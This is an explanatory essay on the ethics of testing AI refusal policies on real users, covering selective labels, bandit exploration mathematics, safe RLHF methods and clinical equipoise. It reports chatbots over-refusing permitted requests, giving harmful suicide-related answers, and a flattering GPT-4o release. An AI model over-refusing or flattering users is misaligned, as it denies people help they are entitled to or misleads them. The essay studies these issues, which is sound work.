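# The ethics of experimenting on users to learn what an AI should refuse

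## What it means to test refusals on users

A *refusal* is a reply in which an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini declines all or part of a request because of a safety rule or policy. The *refusal policy* determines what the system answers, partly answers or refuses. Companies write down part of this policy, and the model learns the rest from examples in training, so no document contains all of it. To find out whether its policy is too strict or too loose, a company can ask experts, try made-up prompts or study old conversations. It can also change the policy for some real users and observe the results. This is an experiment on people, most of whom will not know they are in it.

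Refusals come in degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives its automated grader a five-step scale: a full answer, a hedged or partial one, a plain "can't help", a refusal that cites policy, and a reply that turns down even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "partial compliance" for the middle course of giving general information without the details a person could act on.

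One request illustrates most of the difficulty. An anonymous user asks what dose of a common painkiller, such as paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), is dangerous. A parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cabinet and a person thinking about suicide might both type exactly those words. The answer could prompt the parent to get the child to hospital in time, or it could help the other person complete a plan to overdose.

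Nobody knows how many of the people who ask are parents and how many are in crisis, and poisoning records, which don't count people who only asked, point in opposite directions. US poison centres classed 76.4% of their 2022 cases as unintentional and 18.9% as intentional, according to *Comparing intentional and unintentional poisoning among patients presenting to the emergency department*. In Scotland, *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* puts between 77% and 91% of each year's recorded paracetamol overdoses from 2010 to 2023 under "intentional or undetermined". The US figures cover every substance, including cleaning products, while the Scottish figures cover only paracetamol and combine intentional overdoses with those nobody could classify.

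How chatbots respond to questions about suicide depends partly on whether the user reaches them through an app or an API, the programming interface on which outside developers build their own products. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots. They asked each question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the API. Thirteen clinicians had already rated the risk of answering each question directly. The apps gave a direct answer to high-risk questions 48.4% of the time and the APIs 80.1%. For very-high-risk questions, the rates were 4.6% and 24.8%. The study doesn't show which rates are closer to right, because it graded the text of replies to researchers and involved no parents or people in crisis whom the answers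 could have helped or harmed.

*Over-refusal* means refusing a request that it would have been right to answer. Textbook cases are easy to recognize from the wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program, which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". The painkiller case is harder because the words are the same whoever types them, so reading them more carefully does not show whether refusing is a mistake.

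Over-refusal and harmful answers also occur together. For *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) entered ten suicide-related queries into five AI tools in early 2024. Some of the queries were copied word for word from the searches of people who later went to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About 5% of the replies contained harmful material, all of it from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Only 24% gave a crisis line, and 4% offered anything based on proven suicide prevention methods. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern may persist. The 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes recent work in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios and missed more obvious high-risk ones.

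### The missing outcome

Suppose the chatbot refuses the painkiller question. The company's log records the question and the refusal, but not what an answer would have done. If the user was the parent, the company will never find out that a figure would have got the child to a doctor an hour sooner. Even after five years of such refusals, the log will contain no sign that the policy is wrong.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court only finds out whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring, credit and social media moderation.

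Old data is useful for evaluating a stricter rule but provides very little evidence about a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Where the AI was stricter than the officer, the company could easily check the AI's decision, because the loan had been made and the borrower had either repaid it or not. Where the AI would have lent and the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

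How little has an exact measure. Take a live policy and a candidate to replace it, and let ℓ be the cost of a wrongful refusal when a wrongful answer costs 1. Working from a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D’Amour shows that the range between the best and the worst the candidate could turn out to be, relative to the live policy, has width

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(live policy refuses and candidate answers).

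Suppose the live policy refuses 600 of every 1,000 painkiller questions, and the candidate would answer 200 of those 600 and change nothing else. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the width is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, because the candidate could make anywhere from 200 fewer to 200 more mistakes per 1,000 questions than the live policy. Collecting ten times as many chats under the live policy would not narrow that range.

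Letting a policy learn from its own results doesn't help either if it only sees the cases it accepts. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that makes money if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only above some credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, then fits a model to the repayments and uses it to decide later loans. With a starting cutoff of 650 or more, the resulting decisions were close to useless no matter how many repayments the bank collected. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a rule that starts too strict will probably never reach the best one. The bank can avoid this problem by accepting some applicants at every score, either at random or on a schedule such as every tenth case. Deciding every case by coin flip would yield the most information,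 but they call this unethical in practice, since in bail decisions it would mean tossing a coin over who goes free.

Accepting a few unpromising cases to gather evidence is a form of *exploration*, which means choosing an action that looks worse or riskier on present knowledge in order to learn from its result. People often fail to explore. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), volunteers drew balls from two identical bags after lopsided early draws had made one bag look better. The volunteers showed no lasting bias when the draws could win them money, but signs of the false impression persisted when the draws could lose them money. A company's safety staff are arguably in a similar position to the volunteers who could lose money, because they hear about answers that went wrong but seldom about the many more that went fine.

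But the comparison with lending overstates how much a chatbot company can learn about outcomes. A bank that makes a loan finds out whether the borrower repays, while a company that answers the painkiller question sees, at most, the user's next message. The bank also knows that it earns nothing from a loan it refuses, but the chatbot company doesn't see whether a user it refuses phones a poison line, tries a forum or gives up. The company could therefore take the risk of answering and still not learn what it wanted to know.

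### Four practices that people confuse

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, called *arms*, and compares the results. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network that shows some users a feed sorted by a new algorithm, shows the rest the old feed, and compares the average number of likes. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the algorithm. Ethics boards review university research on people, but Polonioli and colleagues note that companies rarely submit their A/B tests to such review. In a test of refusals, a *stricter arm* refuses requests that the current policy answers, and a *looser arm* answers requests that the current policy refuses.

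A company can also change what its AI refuses by releasing an update to everyone at once, without knowing how it affects safety. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. Few people would call such a release an experiment, because it has no comparison group and may not be meant to answer a question. But it can expose far more users to an unknown risk than a test on one percent of them would.

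The stricter arm of a test may be safer for the person in crisis, but the parent assigned to it loses an answer that was available the day before and that other parents still get. A company can learn part of what it wants to know through a *shadow test*, which runs the new safeguard on real traffic and records its decisions without changing what users see. This shows how many extra refusals the safeguard would produce, but not what the refused users would have done next.

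A test arm with a looser refusal policy measures the missing outcome directly, but it is the hardest of these tests to defend. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, writes that such a test requires "intentionally complying on the risky prompts the policy would otherwise refuse". In the painkiller case, the company would give the figure to a randomly chosen group of users. Some of them would be people in crisis who would have received a hotline number the day before. The company would be answering requests it has already judged too dangerous to answer, because it doubts that judgment.

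Then there is the option of handing the choice to an algorithm, which works out by itself which users get the riskier treatment and adjusts as results come in. Meta has done this, though not with a chatbot. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe a system that decides how Instagram and Facebook respond to accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of users' data. The possible responses run from doing nothing to disabling the account. For each account the system

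- predicts how much abuse, and how much loss of ordinary use, would follow from each response;
- combines the predictions into one score, using weights that set how much lost use a given cut in abuse is worth;
- draws a random value from the uncertainty around each score, and picks the response that comes out best.

The random draw is there on purpose. It makes the system try, now and then, a response with little data behind it.

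In two-week comparisons, the system cut scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook against the hand-written rules it replaced, with no significant harm to ordinary use. When engineers added a new response on Facebook, the accounts under the system at first showed more automated requests and less normal activity while it was learning, and its choices took about a month to settle. The two main experiments covered about 2 million accounts. Meta included only accounts that its classifiers flagged with at least 90% precision, so up to about 200,000 of them could have belonged to ordinary users. No users gave consent beyond accepting the terms of service. The model also leaves out how its choices affect people other than the account holder, because modelling those effects would take too many resources. That may be tolerable for scraping, but a system that chose who gets the dangerous dose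 would then ignore the effects on everyone except the user.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue that autonomous experimentation of this kind carries its own risks, which the public disputes over Facebook's experiments largely missed. An A/B test has a start, an end and a fixed split, so a reviewer can examine it beforehand and a user could in principle agree to it. A system that never stops exploring gives them nothing so definite to review or agree to, which may be one source of those risks.

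A system can adjust itself without exploration. *LiSA* (2026) presents a guardrail, a filter that passes or blocks what an AI agent is about to do. After release, the guardrail corrects itself using the mistakes that users report. It applies a broad new rule only once there is enough evidence for it, and it does not deliberately take risks to get that evidence. Its weak point would be its reliance on reports, since a parent might complain about a refusal, but a person who has used an answer to take an overdose will probably not report it.

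### Who pays for a mistake

A refusal policy can lead an AI to wrongly refuse a request or wrongly answer one. A wrongful refusal harms the user who came for help, and in the painkiller case it also harms the toddler, who isn't a user. A wrongful answer may harm the user who receives it or a *bystander*, a person put at risk by an experiment they are not part of. For example, someone could want the dose in order to poison a partner. The bystander has not accepted any terms of service and cannot opt out.

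Companies can see the harm from a bad answer more easily than the harm from a wrongful refusal. D'Amour observes a similar imbalance in lending, where a bad loan hurts the lender and shows up in its accounts, while a wrongful rejection hurts the applicant and goes unrecorded. Van Meter and colleagues note that US law shields search engines from liability for what other people publish, whereas an AI company counts as the creator of its model's replies and could be liable for the harm they cause. When a chatbot refuses to help a parent with a sick child, the parent just closes the window. Kireyev finds that with several models, users are less likely to continue after a refusal, so companies do lose some customers this way, but those losses reflect annoyance and are a poor measure of harm to people like the child.

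Any refusal policy, even an unwritten one, therefore implies some number of parents turned away for each person in crisis kept from the figure. Experiments might show that the current trade-off is a bad one. If experts genuinely disagree about which arm of an experiment is better (medical ethicists call this clinical equipoise), there is at least a case for running it. But the people who gain from a better policy are mostly those who ask later, while the risk falls on those who ask during the test and on people near them. The ethical question is when it is acceptable to put users at risk to improve the system.

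## How much harm it takes to learn: the mathematics of exploration

A gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates. The gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it, and money spent on a poor machine could have gone into a better one. Mathematicians call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. It arises whenever someone must choose repeatedly among actions of unknown value and sees only the result of the action they took.

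When a chatbot handles borderline requests, the two machines are "answer" and "refuse". Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a problem of almost exactly this form in *Learning When Not to Learn*. On each round, their learner either commits to acting or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0. Committing can score at most 1 but has no lower limit, because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely does unlimited good. For the painkiller question, the score for answering would be how much better or worse things turned out than if the chatbot had refused.

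*Regret* is the score that a learner gives up by not knowing the better action from the start. Over T requests,

regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of (score of the better action on request t − score of the action taken on request t).

Suppose answering the painkiller question is worth v on average. If v is negative, a chatbot that always refuses has no regret. If v is positive, it loses v on every request, so its regret after T requests is v × T. Because of the missing-outcome problem, the company's records look the same in both cases. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per request shrinks towards zero, which a policy of always refusing can't guarantee.

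Whether v is positive depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a useful one. Count a useful answer as 1 and a harmful answer as −c, and let p be the share of answers that do harm. Then

v = (1 − p) − p × c,

which is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + c). If one overdose outweighs 9,999 helped parents, answering is worthwhile only when it causes fewer than 1 overdose per 10,000 answers. Mathematics can't supply c. But once the company has chosen a value, it knows how rare the harm has to be, and it can work out how many answers it would take to check.

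Many bandit algorithms explore optimistically, rating each action at the top of the range that the evidence allows, so an untried action keeps a high rating until bad results lower it. Liaw and Plaut object that this makes sense only if later gains can make up for early mistakes, which nearly all the theory of such learning assumes.

### Two calculations

Say the company answers n painkiller questions and nobody comes to harm. If each answer carries the same independent risk p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

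(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 answers without harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To bring that limit below the 1 in 10,000 in the example above, the company would need about 30,000 answers without an overdose.

That assumes the company would hear about an overdose. If it hears about only one in ten, then n answers with no reported overdoses limit the rate of reported overdoses to 3/n but the actual rate only to 30/n, so the company needs 300,000 answers instead.

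The other calculation is for an A/B test. Suppose serious harm befalls 1 in 10,000 users in the stricter arm, and the company wants to know whether the looser arm would raise that to 2 in 10,000. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of users in each arm is

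n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this comes to about 235,000 users per arm. If the rise is real, we should expect about 23.5 cases of serious harm in the stricter arm and about 47 in the looser arm, or about 24 extra people harmed.

Multiplying n by p₂ − p₁ gives the extra harm directly. When harm is rare, it is very nearly

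7.85 × (k + 1)/(k − 1), where k = p₂/p₁.

The harm rate itself has dropped out, and only the ratio matters. If the baseline were 1 in a million, the test would need a hundred times as many users but would still harm about 24 extra people. The formula also shows that slight dangers cost more to detect than gross ones:

| Serious harm per 10,000 users | Users needed per arm | Expected extra people harmed |
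| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 rises to 1.1 | 16.5 million | 165 |
| 1 rises to 1.5 | 785,000 | 39 |
| 1 rises to 2 | 235,000 | 24 |
| 1 rises to 5 | 29,000 | 12 |

(The approximation is rough in the last row, where the stricter arm would have only about three cases.)

Leaving a wrong policy in force could harm far more than 24 people. Suppose 10 million people a month ask questions of this kind. If the company loosened its policy for all of them without a test, and the risk doubled, about 1,000 extra people would come to harm each month, more than 24 of them on the first day. The present strict policy may instead be the dangerous one, because refusals delay treatment. In that case, about 1,000 extra people are already coming to harm each month, and the looser arm of a test would spare about 24 of them.

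On these numbers the test seems worthwhile whichever policy is worse. But if the looser policy is worse, the existing policy would have protected the 24 people harmed, and the company deliberately exposed them to that risk. An 80% chance of detecting a real doubling also leaves a 20% chance of missing it, in which case the company would have harmed 24 people and might then release the looser policy to everyone.

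### Keeping the total near a baseline

*Conservative bandits* are algorithms that may explore only while their total score stays close to what a trusted baseline policy would have earned. If the baseline averages μ₀ per request, one common version of the rule requires, after every request t,

total score so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Here α is the fraction of the baseline's score that the company is willing to risk. Suppose the baseline averages μ₀ = 1 point per request and α = 0.05. After 1,000 requests under the baseline, the total is about 1,000 points and the minimum allowed is 950, so the algorithm can lose 50 points by exploring. If an exploratory answer scores at most 10 points below the baseline, the algorithm can try about five before it has to return to the baseline and rebuild its margin.

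According to Liaw and Plaut, methods of this kind generally need to know in advance the most damage a single step can do and the margin by which the baseline meets the limit. A company could estimate that margin for its present policy, but it would struggle to bound the damage from one answer about poisons. The rule also depends heavily on what the total includes. If it includes requests for recipes and spreadsheets, the benefits of a million ordinary conversations could offset the harm of several overdoses.

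Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a similar objection about medicine. A limit on the average over all patients lets an algorithm treat many patients by the baseline and then spend everything it has saved on one. Existing algorithms do exactly this, they point out, because an uninterrupted run of exploration teaches the most. They propose a separate budget η for every patient. At each step, let V be the expected score from staying with the baseline, and let Q be the expected score from taking the exploratory step and then returning to the baseline. Their rule is

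sum over the patient's steps so far of max(V − Q, 0) ≤ η,

and it has to hold for all patients at once with high probability. Because of the max, a good step later on can't cancel a bad one. The baseline also improves as data come in, so an algorithm that has discovered a good treatment can't go on trying much worse ones.

To meet the rule, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of the patient's deficit and returns to the baseline once the estimate passes η/2. If it always explored at the start of treatment, it would never learn about late stages of disease. So it records the patient's state when it stops exploring, waits until a later patient reaches the same state, and resumes from there. On sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, the algorithm learned about as efficiently as existing methods and broke the per-patient limit much less often.

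Xu and colleagues have to assume that no single exploratory step reduces expected value by more than η/2, and that a patient will eventually pass through every state under any policy. The second assumption is hard to accept for a fatal disease. V and Q are also averages over possible outcomes, so a one in 10,000 chance of death counts as one ten-thousandth of a death, which fits easily within a small harm budget.

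### A guarantee for each user

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in the client's interest. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, ask whether a recommendation system can do the same and still explore. They compare each recommendation with a default, which is what the user would have chosen without the system. The system may pick its recommendation by lottery, but the lottery must be at least as good as the default on everything the system knows:

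sum over actions r of Pr(r) × E(score of r | what the system knows) ≥ E(score of the default | what the system knows).

Their example has three actions. The first scores anywhere from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20 and the third from 0 to 10, with all whole numbers equally likely. The averages are 15, 10 and 5, so the first action is the default. Each action's score is fixed, so one try reveals it. The first user has to get the default. If it scores above 10, the system can never try anything else, because both alternatives have lower averages. If it scores 5 or less, the system can try both.

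Suppose the default scores 8, and the system expects the second action to score 10 and the third to score 5. The system may then recommend the second action with probability p and the third with probability 1 − p, as long as 10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 8, which means p must be at least 0.6. So up to 40% of the time, the user may get an action that the system expects to be worse than the default. Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter guarantee, under which the system may never recommend such an action.

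Under the guarantee, a company that refuses by default can't test a looser policy if the only alternative is an answer it expects to do net harm. If refusing is valued at 0, any lottery that sometimes gives that answer averages less than 0. The company could run the test if it also had a third kind of reply that it expected to be better than refusing, such as partial compliance. With a partial reply valued at +2 and a full answer at −3, it could give the full answer up to 40% of the time and the partial reply otherwise. But the partial replies would not benefit the users who got the full answer.

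The system must know the default and the range of likely scores for every action. It must also be able to learn an action's score from one try. That makes sense for a road that is either congested or clear, but not for an answer that saves one user's child and kills the next user. Under the strictest duty, the system must give every user whatever looks best at the time, so it rarely learns much. Bahar and colleagues write that it may be impossible to relax this duty in some fields, such as banking and health care.

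### Dividing the cost between groups

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study which users bear the burden of exploration. They define a group's regret as the usual sum, taken only over that group's requests. In their simplest example, groups A and B can both use option 1, which is worst for both. A's alternative is a little better, and B's is much better. Somebody has to try option 1 often enough to establish that it is bad. A user from A loses less by trying it, so the policy with the lowest total regret makes A do all the exploring while B benefits without doing any. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, policies that minimize total regret treat some group this way, and that they tend to exploit the most disadvantaged groups when they can.

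Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let a group's gain be the regret that it avoids by sharing information, compared with learning on its own. The fair policy maximizes

sum over groups g of log(gain of g).

As any group's gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the policy can't leave a group with nothing.

Suppose that A on its own would need 1,600 tries of option 1, losing 1 point on each, and B would need only 100, losing 4 points on each, because a larger difference takes fewer tries to detect. If the groups pool their results, they need 1,600 tries between them. The policy with the lowest total regret gives all of these to A, which gains nothing, while B saves 400 points. The Nash solution moves 50 tries to B, so A saves 50 points and B saves 200. Total regret rises from 1,600 to 1,750, still less than the 2,000 that the groups would lose separately.

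Baek and Farias also tried the method on real data about warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. It spread the savings more evenly across race and age groups but slightly increased total regret.

The planner has to know which group each person belongs to, how often each group turns up and which options each group has. A chatbot company can sort users by country or account age, but it can't tell the parent from the person in crisis. If it could, it would have little need for the experiment. The method also divides regret only among users, which leaves out other people who could be harmed, such as a partner who is poisoned.

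Learning alongside others may not always help a subgroup. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) reports a result by Raghavan and colleagues in which a subgroup loses more to exploration when a majority population joins it, although the extra data speed up learning overall. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological because it relies on a fixed time horizon and the effect vanishes in the long run. But tests on users do end, so a subgroup in one may still suffer the extra losses.

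### Abstaining when a mistake may be irreparable

All these limits allow some exploration of actions that might turn out badly. Liaw and Plaut ask what a learner can do when a single mistake might be irreparable and it has no human to consult. Without further assumptions, it can do nothing useful. If one of two untried actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, the learner can only guess which is which.

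So they assume the learner starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. They represent each input as a point x, with the most familiar input at the origin, and measure unfamiliarity by the distance ‖x‖. The scores for committing on two inputs can't differ by more than L times the distance between them. This lets the learner infer something about an input from its neighbours.

Two proofs show that caution is necessary and that it has limits. In the first, the score for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Any learner that always commits on its first round then has infinite expected regret, whatever it does afterwards. In the second, all T inputs lie at distance T from the origin, and committing might score 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. No algorithm does well in both cases, because one that never commits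 loses T points in the good case and one that commits even once loses LT − 1 points in the bad case.

Between these extremes Liaw and Plaut offer an algorithm:

- It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T and always abstains outside it.
- It divides the region into small cubes and keeps an average score for each.
- Inside a cube it commits, and goes on committing until even an optimistic reading of the average is below zero. After that it abstains in that cube permanently.

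For inputs with n dimensions, the regret grows roughly as T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2), apart from logarithmic factors, plus the expected number of inputs that fall outside the region. The power rises from 2/3 with one dimension to about 0.99 with 100, at which point the learner barely improves on one that never learns. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions or more.

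The algorithm also has to be given L and the amount of noise in the scores, and it assumes that inputs keep coming from the same source. In the painkiller question, the parent and the person in crisis type the same words and so sit at the same point x, which means the model can treat the difference between them only as noise. The model also assumes that the benefit of committing has a ceiling while the harm doesn't, but an answer that saves a toddler does as much good as a fatal one does harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model stays irreparable, since a large enough T makes any loss small by comparison. But a death is just as serious however many requests the chatbot handles afterward.

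### Limits on exploration in language models

Companies usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of replies and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Some researchers have tried to build safety limits into this process.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one scorer for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, which they call cost. They then split the prompts in two. On one part they train a model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. On the other part, which the model hasn't seen, they run a safety test. With the threshold at 0, the model passes if

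average cost + t × s/√m ≤ 0,

where m is the number of test replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t is a multiplier that depends on how confident the company wants to be. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the company can keep its old model.

Chittepu and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 10% and saw no failures in 30 trials on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials limit the failure rate to about 10%, so the experiment was just large enough to support the guarantee. The researchers also compared the method with the earlier Safe RLHF, which limits average measured harm without the statistical margin. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's reply less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. No live users took part. The human judgments came from an existing dataset, and trained scoring models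 and GPT-4 did the evaluation. The guarantee also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in training, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

A model that is safe at the end of training may have been unsafe along the way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every version that produces replies during training to meet the safety limits. Their method makes small random changes to the model, asks evaluators to compare the replies before and after, and uses the answers to work out which way to move. The altered copies have to be safe too, since people see what they write. For a single limit, the method maximizes

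helpfulness + λ × log(safety score − required safety score),

where λ is a small positive number. As the model nears the limit the logarithm plunges, which pushes the model back. The method also keeps each step small enough that it can't use up more than half of the remaining margin. The company needs a starting model that it knows to be safe, and it needs to know how quickly the scores can change as the model changes.

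Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, adjusting only eight parameters. Over three runs, no version fell below the limit, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A competing method that guarantees safety only on average reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions fell below the limit. In place of human feedback, 256 simulated evaluators judged each reply using scores from other AI models. Each step had 1,024 replies to judge for safety, which required about 262,000 verdicts. In the theory, halving the permitted error eventually multiplies the number of human judgments by 256.

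Real evaluators would make the experiment more realistic, but they judge only whether a reply looks harmful, so they wouldn't reveal the missing outcome.

### Averages and individuals

Both of these methods limit average harm, so a model can stay within the limit while giving one person a lethal answer, if enough of its other replies are harmless. Even a model that never exceeds the limit during training may therefore write some dangerous replies.

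A limit on average risk protects individuals if they all face the same risk, because the average is then each person's risk. But the people who ask the painkiller question face different risks. Suppose 1 in 100 of them are in crisis, and the answer kills 1 in 100 of those and nobody else. The average risk is 1 in 10,000. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would meet it, yet each person in crisis would face a risk a hundred times higher.

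Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, try to get closer to the individual by limiting the cost that actually occurs. Their model is a drug whose dose runs from 0 to 1. A higher dose raises both the expected toxicity and its unpredictability, so a dose that is safe on average can still be disastrous for one patient. They require that each patient's toxicity stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose a satisfies this if

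g(a) × [expected toxicity at full dose + κ × √(2 ln(1/δ))] ≤ τ,

where g(a) is the strength of the dose's effect relative to a full dose, and κ measures how much patients vary. Take τ = 1, an expected toxicity of 0.4 and κ = 0.3. A limit on the average would permit the full dose. With δ = 0.01 the bracket is about 1.31, so the new rule permits only about 76% of the full effect.

Doctors would need to know g in advance, along with bounds on how much patients vary and how strongly their characteristics can affect toxicity. They wouldn't need to know a safe starting treatment, since a dose of zero is always safe. This protects individuals better than a limit on average harm would, but with δ = 0.01, as many as 10,000 in a million patients could still exceed the threshold. A chatbot that can only give a figure or withhold it also has no equivalent of a smaller dose.

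### The objection to machines that experiment on people

Bird and colleagues group their concerns about autonomous experiments under three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimizing the risk to them), and justice (distributing that risk fairly). Conservative bandits address the amount of risk, and Baek and Farias address its distribution, but none of the formulas includes autonomy. Regret is calculated the same way whether a user volunteered for the experiment or never knew about it, so minimizing regret doesn't require asking for consent. Bird and colleagues consider these questions urgent because autonomous experiments could reach services that large populations depend on, such as transportation and healthcare.

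Chouldechova and Roth, citing this work, put the objection more bluntly. They write that when each decision concerns a person, exploration sacrifices that person's well-being for the possible benefit of later people, which can sometimes be unethical. But they also ask how much a ban on such sacrifices would slow learning, and whether slower learning would cause unfairness of its own.

One reply is that some systems hardly need to explore deliberately. Chouldechova and Roth point to work by Bastani and colleagues and by Kannan and colleagues, who give conditions under which a learner can choose what looks best for each person and still learn. Roughly, people have to differ enough that these choices already produce varied evidence. Doing what looks best for the current user then no longer conflicts with learning for the benefit of later ones.

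These results apply to linear models, in which each characteristic of a person adds a fixed amount to the expected score, and only when the true relationship has that form. Chouldechova and Roth call them preliminary. They offer little help with a policy that refuses every painkiller question, however varied the users are. A policy that answers people who say a child has swallowed pills would at least produce some answered cases. But to apply what it learned from those cases to people who give no reason, the company would have to assume, without being able to check, that their risk follows the same pattern.

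## Clinical equipoise: what uncertainty would justify a trial

In a *randomized trial*, the medical counterpart of an A/B test, researchers assign patients to treatments at random. But a doctor is supposed to give each patient the best care available, which seems hard to reconcile with choosing the treatment by chance. Medical ethicists have debated this dilemma for about half a century, and a company that randomly answered or refused the painkiller question would face a version of it.

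Research ethicists usually say that assigning treatments by chance is acceptable if there is enough uncertainty about which treatment is better. They call this uncertainty *equipoise*, but they disagree about who has to be uncertain.

### The undecided doctor and the divided profession

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, brought the idea into research ethics in a 1974 book and applied it to the individual doctor. As Paul Miller and Charles Weijer restate his test in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if the doctor is unsure which treatment to prefer. The patient then loses nothing by joining, because the doctor could not have recommended a better treatment.

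In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987) thought hardly any trial could meet this test, because if the evidence has to be exactly balanced, any new result upsets it. Suppose a trial starts with two patients, one on each drug, and only one recovers. The doctor now has a slight reason to prefer that patient's drug, and would have to stop. The first pair of patients contributes as much to the statistical conclusion as the last pair, so a doctor who worries about continuing near the end of a trial should worry just as much after the first result. The evidence was probably unbalanced even before the trial began, because whatever made the new drug worth testing already counts in its favour. Freedman also describes a breast cancer trial that closed because too few patients joined, which the investigators blamed largely on their own existing preference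 for one of the treatments.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by letting only an independent committee see the results until the trial ends. Freedman objects that doctors have a duty to look for information that matters to their patients, so agreeing to stay ignorant is like never phoning the laboratory for a test result. The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most people would give up a modest expected benefit to help produce valuable scientific knowledge. Freedman doubts that enough very ill patients would do this.

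Freedman's solution moves the uncertainty from the doctor to the profession. *Clinical equipoise* exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will. A trial is ethical if this condition holds and researchers can reasonably expect a successful trial to end the disagreement. The doctor can strongly prefer one drug, as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman argues that a private preference has no special authority, because doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge that the profession has tested, and the patient could just as easily have seen a doctor with the opposite hunch. A doctor with a firm preference may have to tell the patient about it, and should explain that colleagues disagree.

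This version replaced Fried's largely because it allowed trials to go ahead. Researchers could start a trial despite promising early evidence and continue until the results would persuade any open-minded expert. It still excludes some trials, and Freedman's example is a trial of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. Supporters of such remedies often press for official tests, but no experts backed Laetrile, so there was no expert disagreement for a trial to resolve.

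### Research without a doctor's duty

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, two American bioethicists, argued in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) that researchers should abandon the principle, because treating patients and studying them are different activities with different ethics. They developed the argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). In a double-blind trial, treatments are assigned at random, and neither doctor nor patient knows which one the patient is getting. Miller and Brody point out that no good doctor would treat a patient this way. If researchers owed participants a doctor's care, such trials would be wrong no matter how divided the experts were about which treatment was better. Since nearly everyone accepts these trials, Miller and Brody conclude that researchers must owe participants something else.

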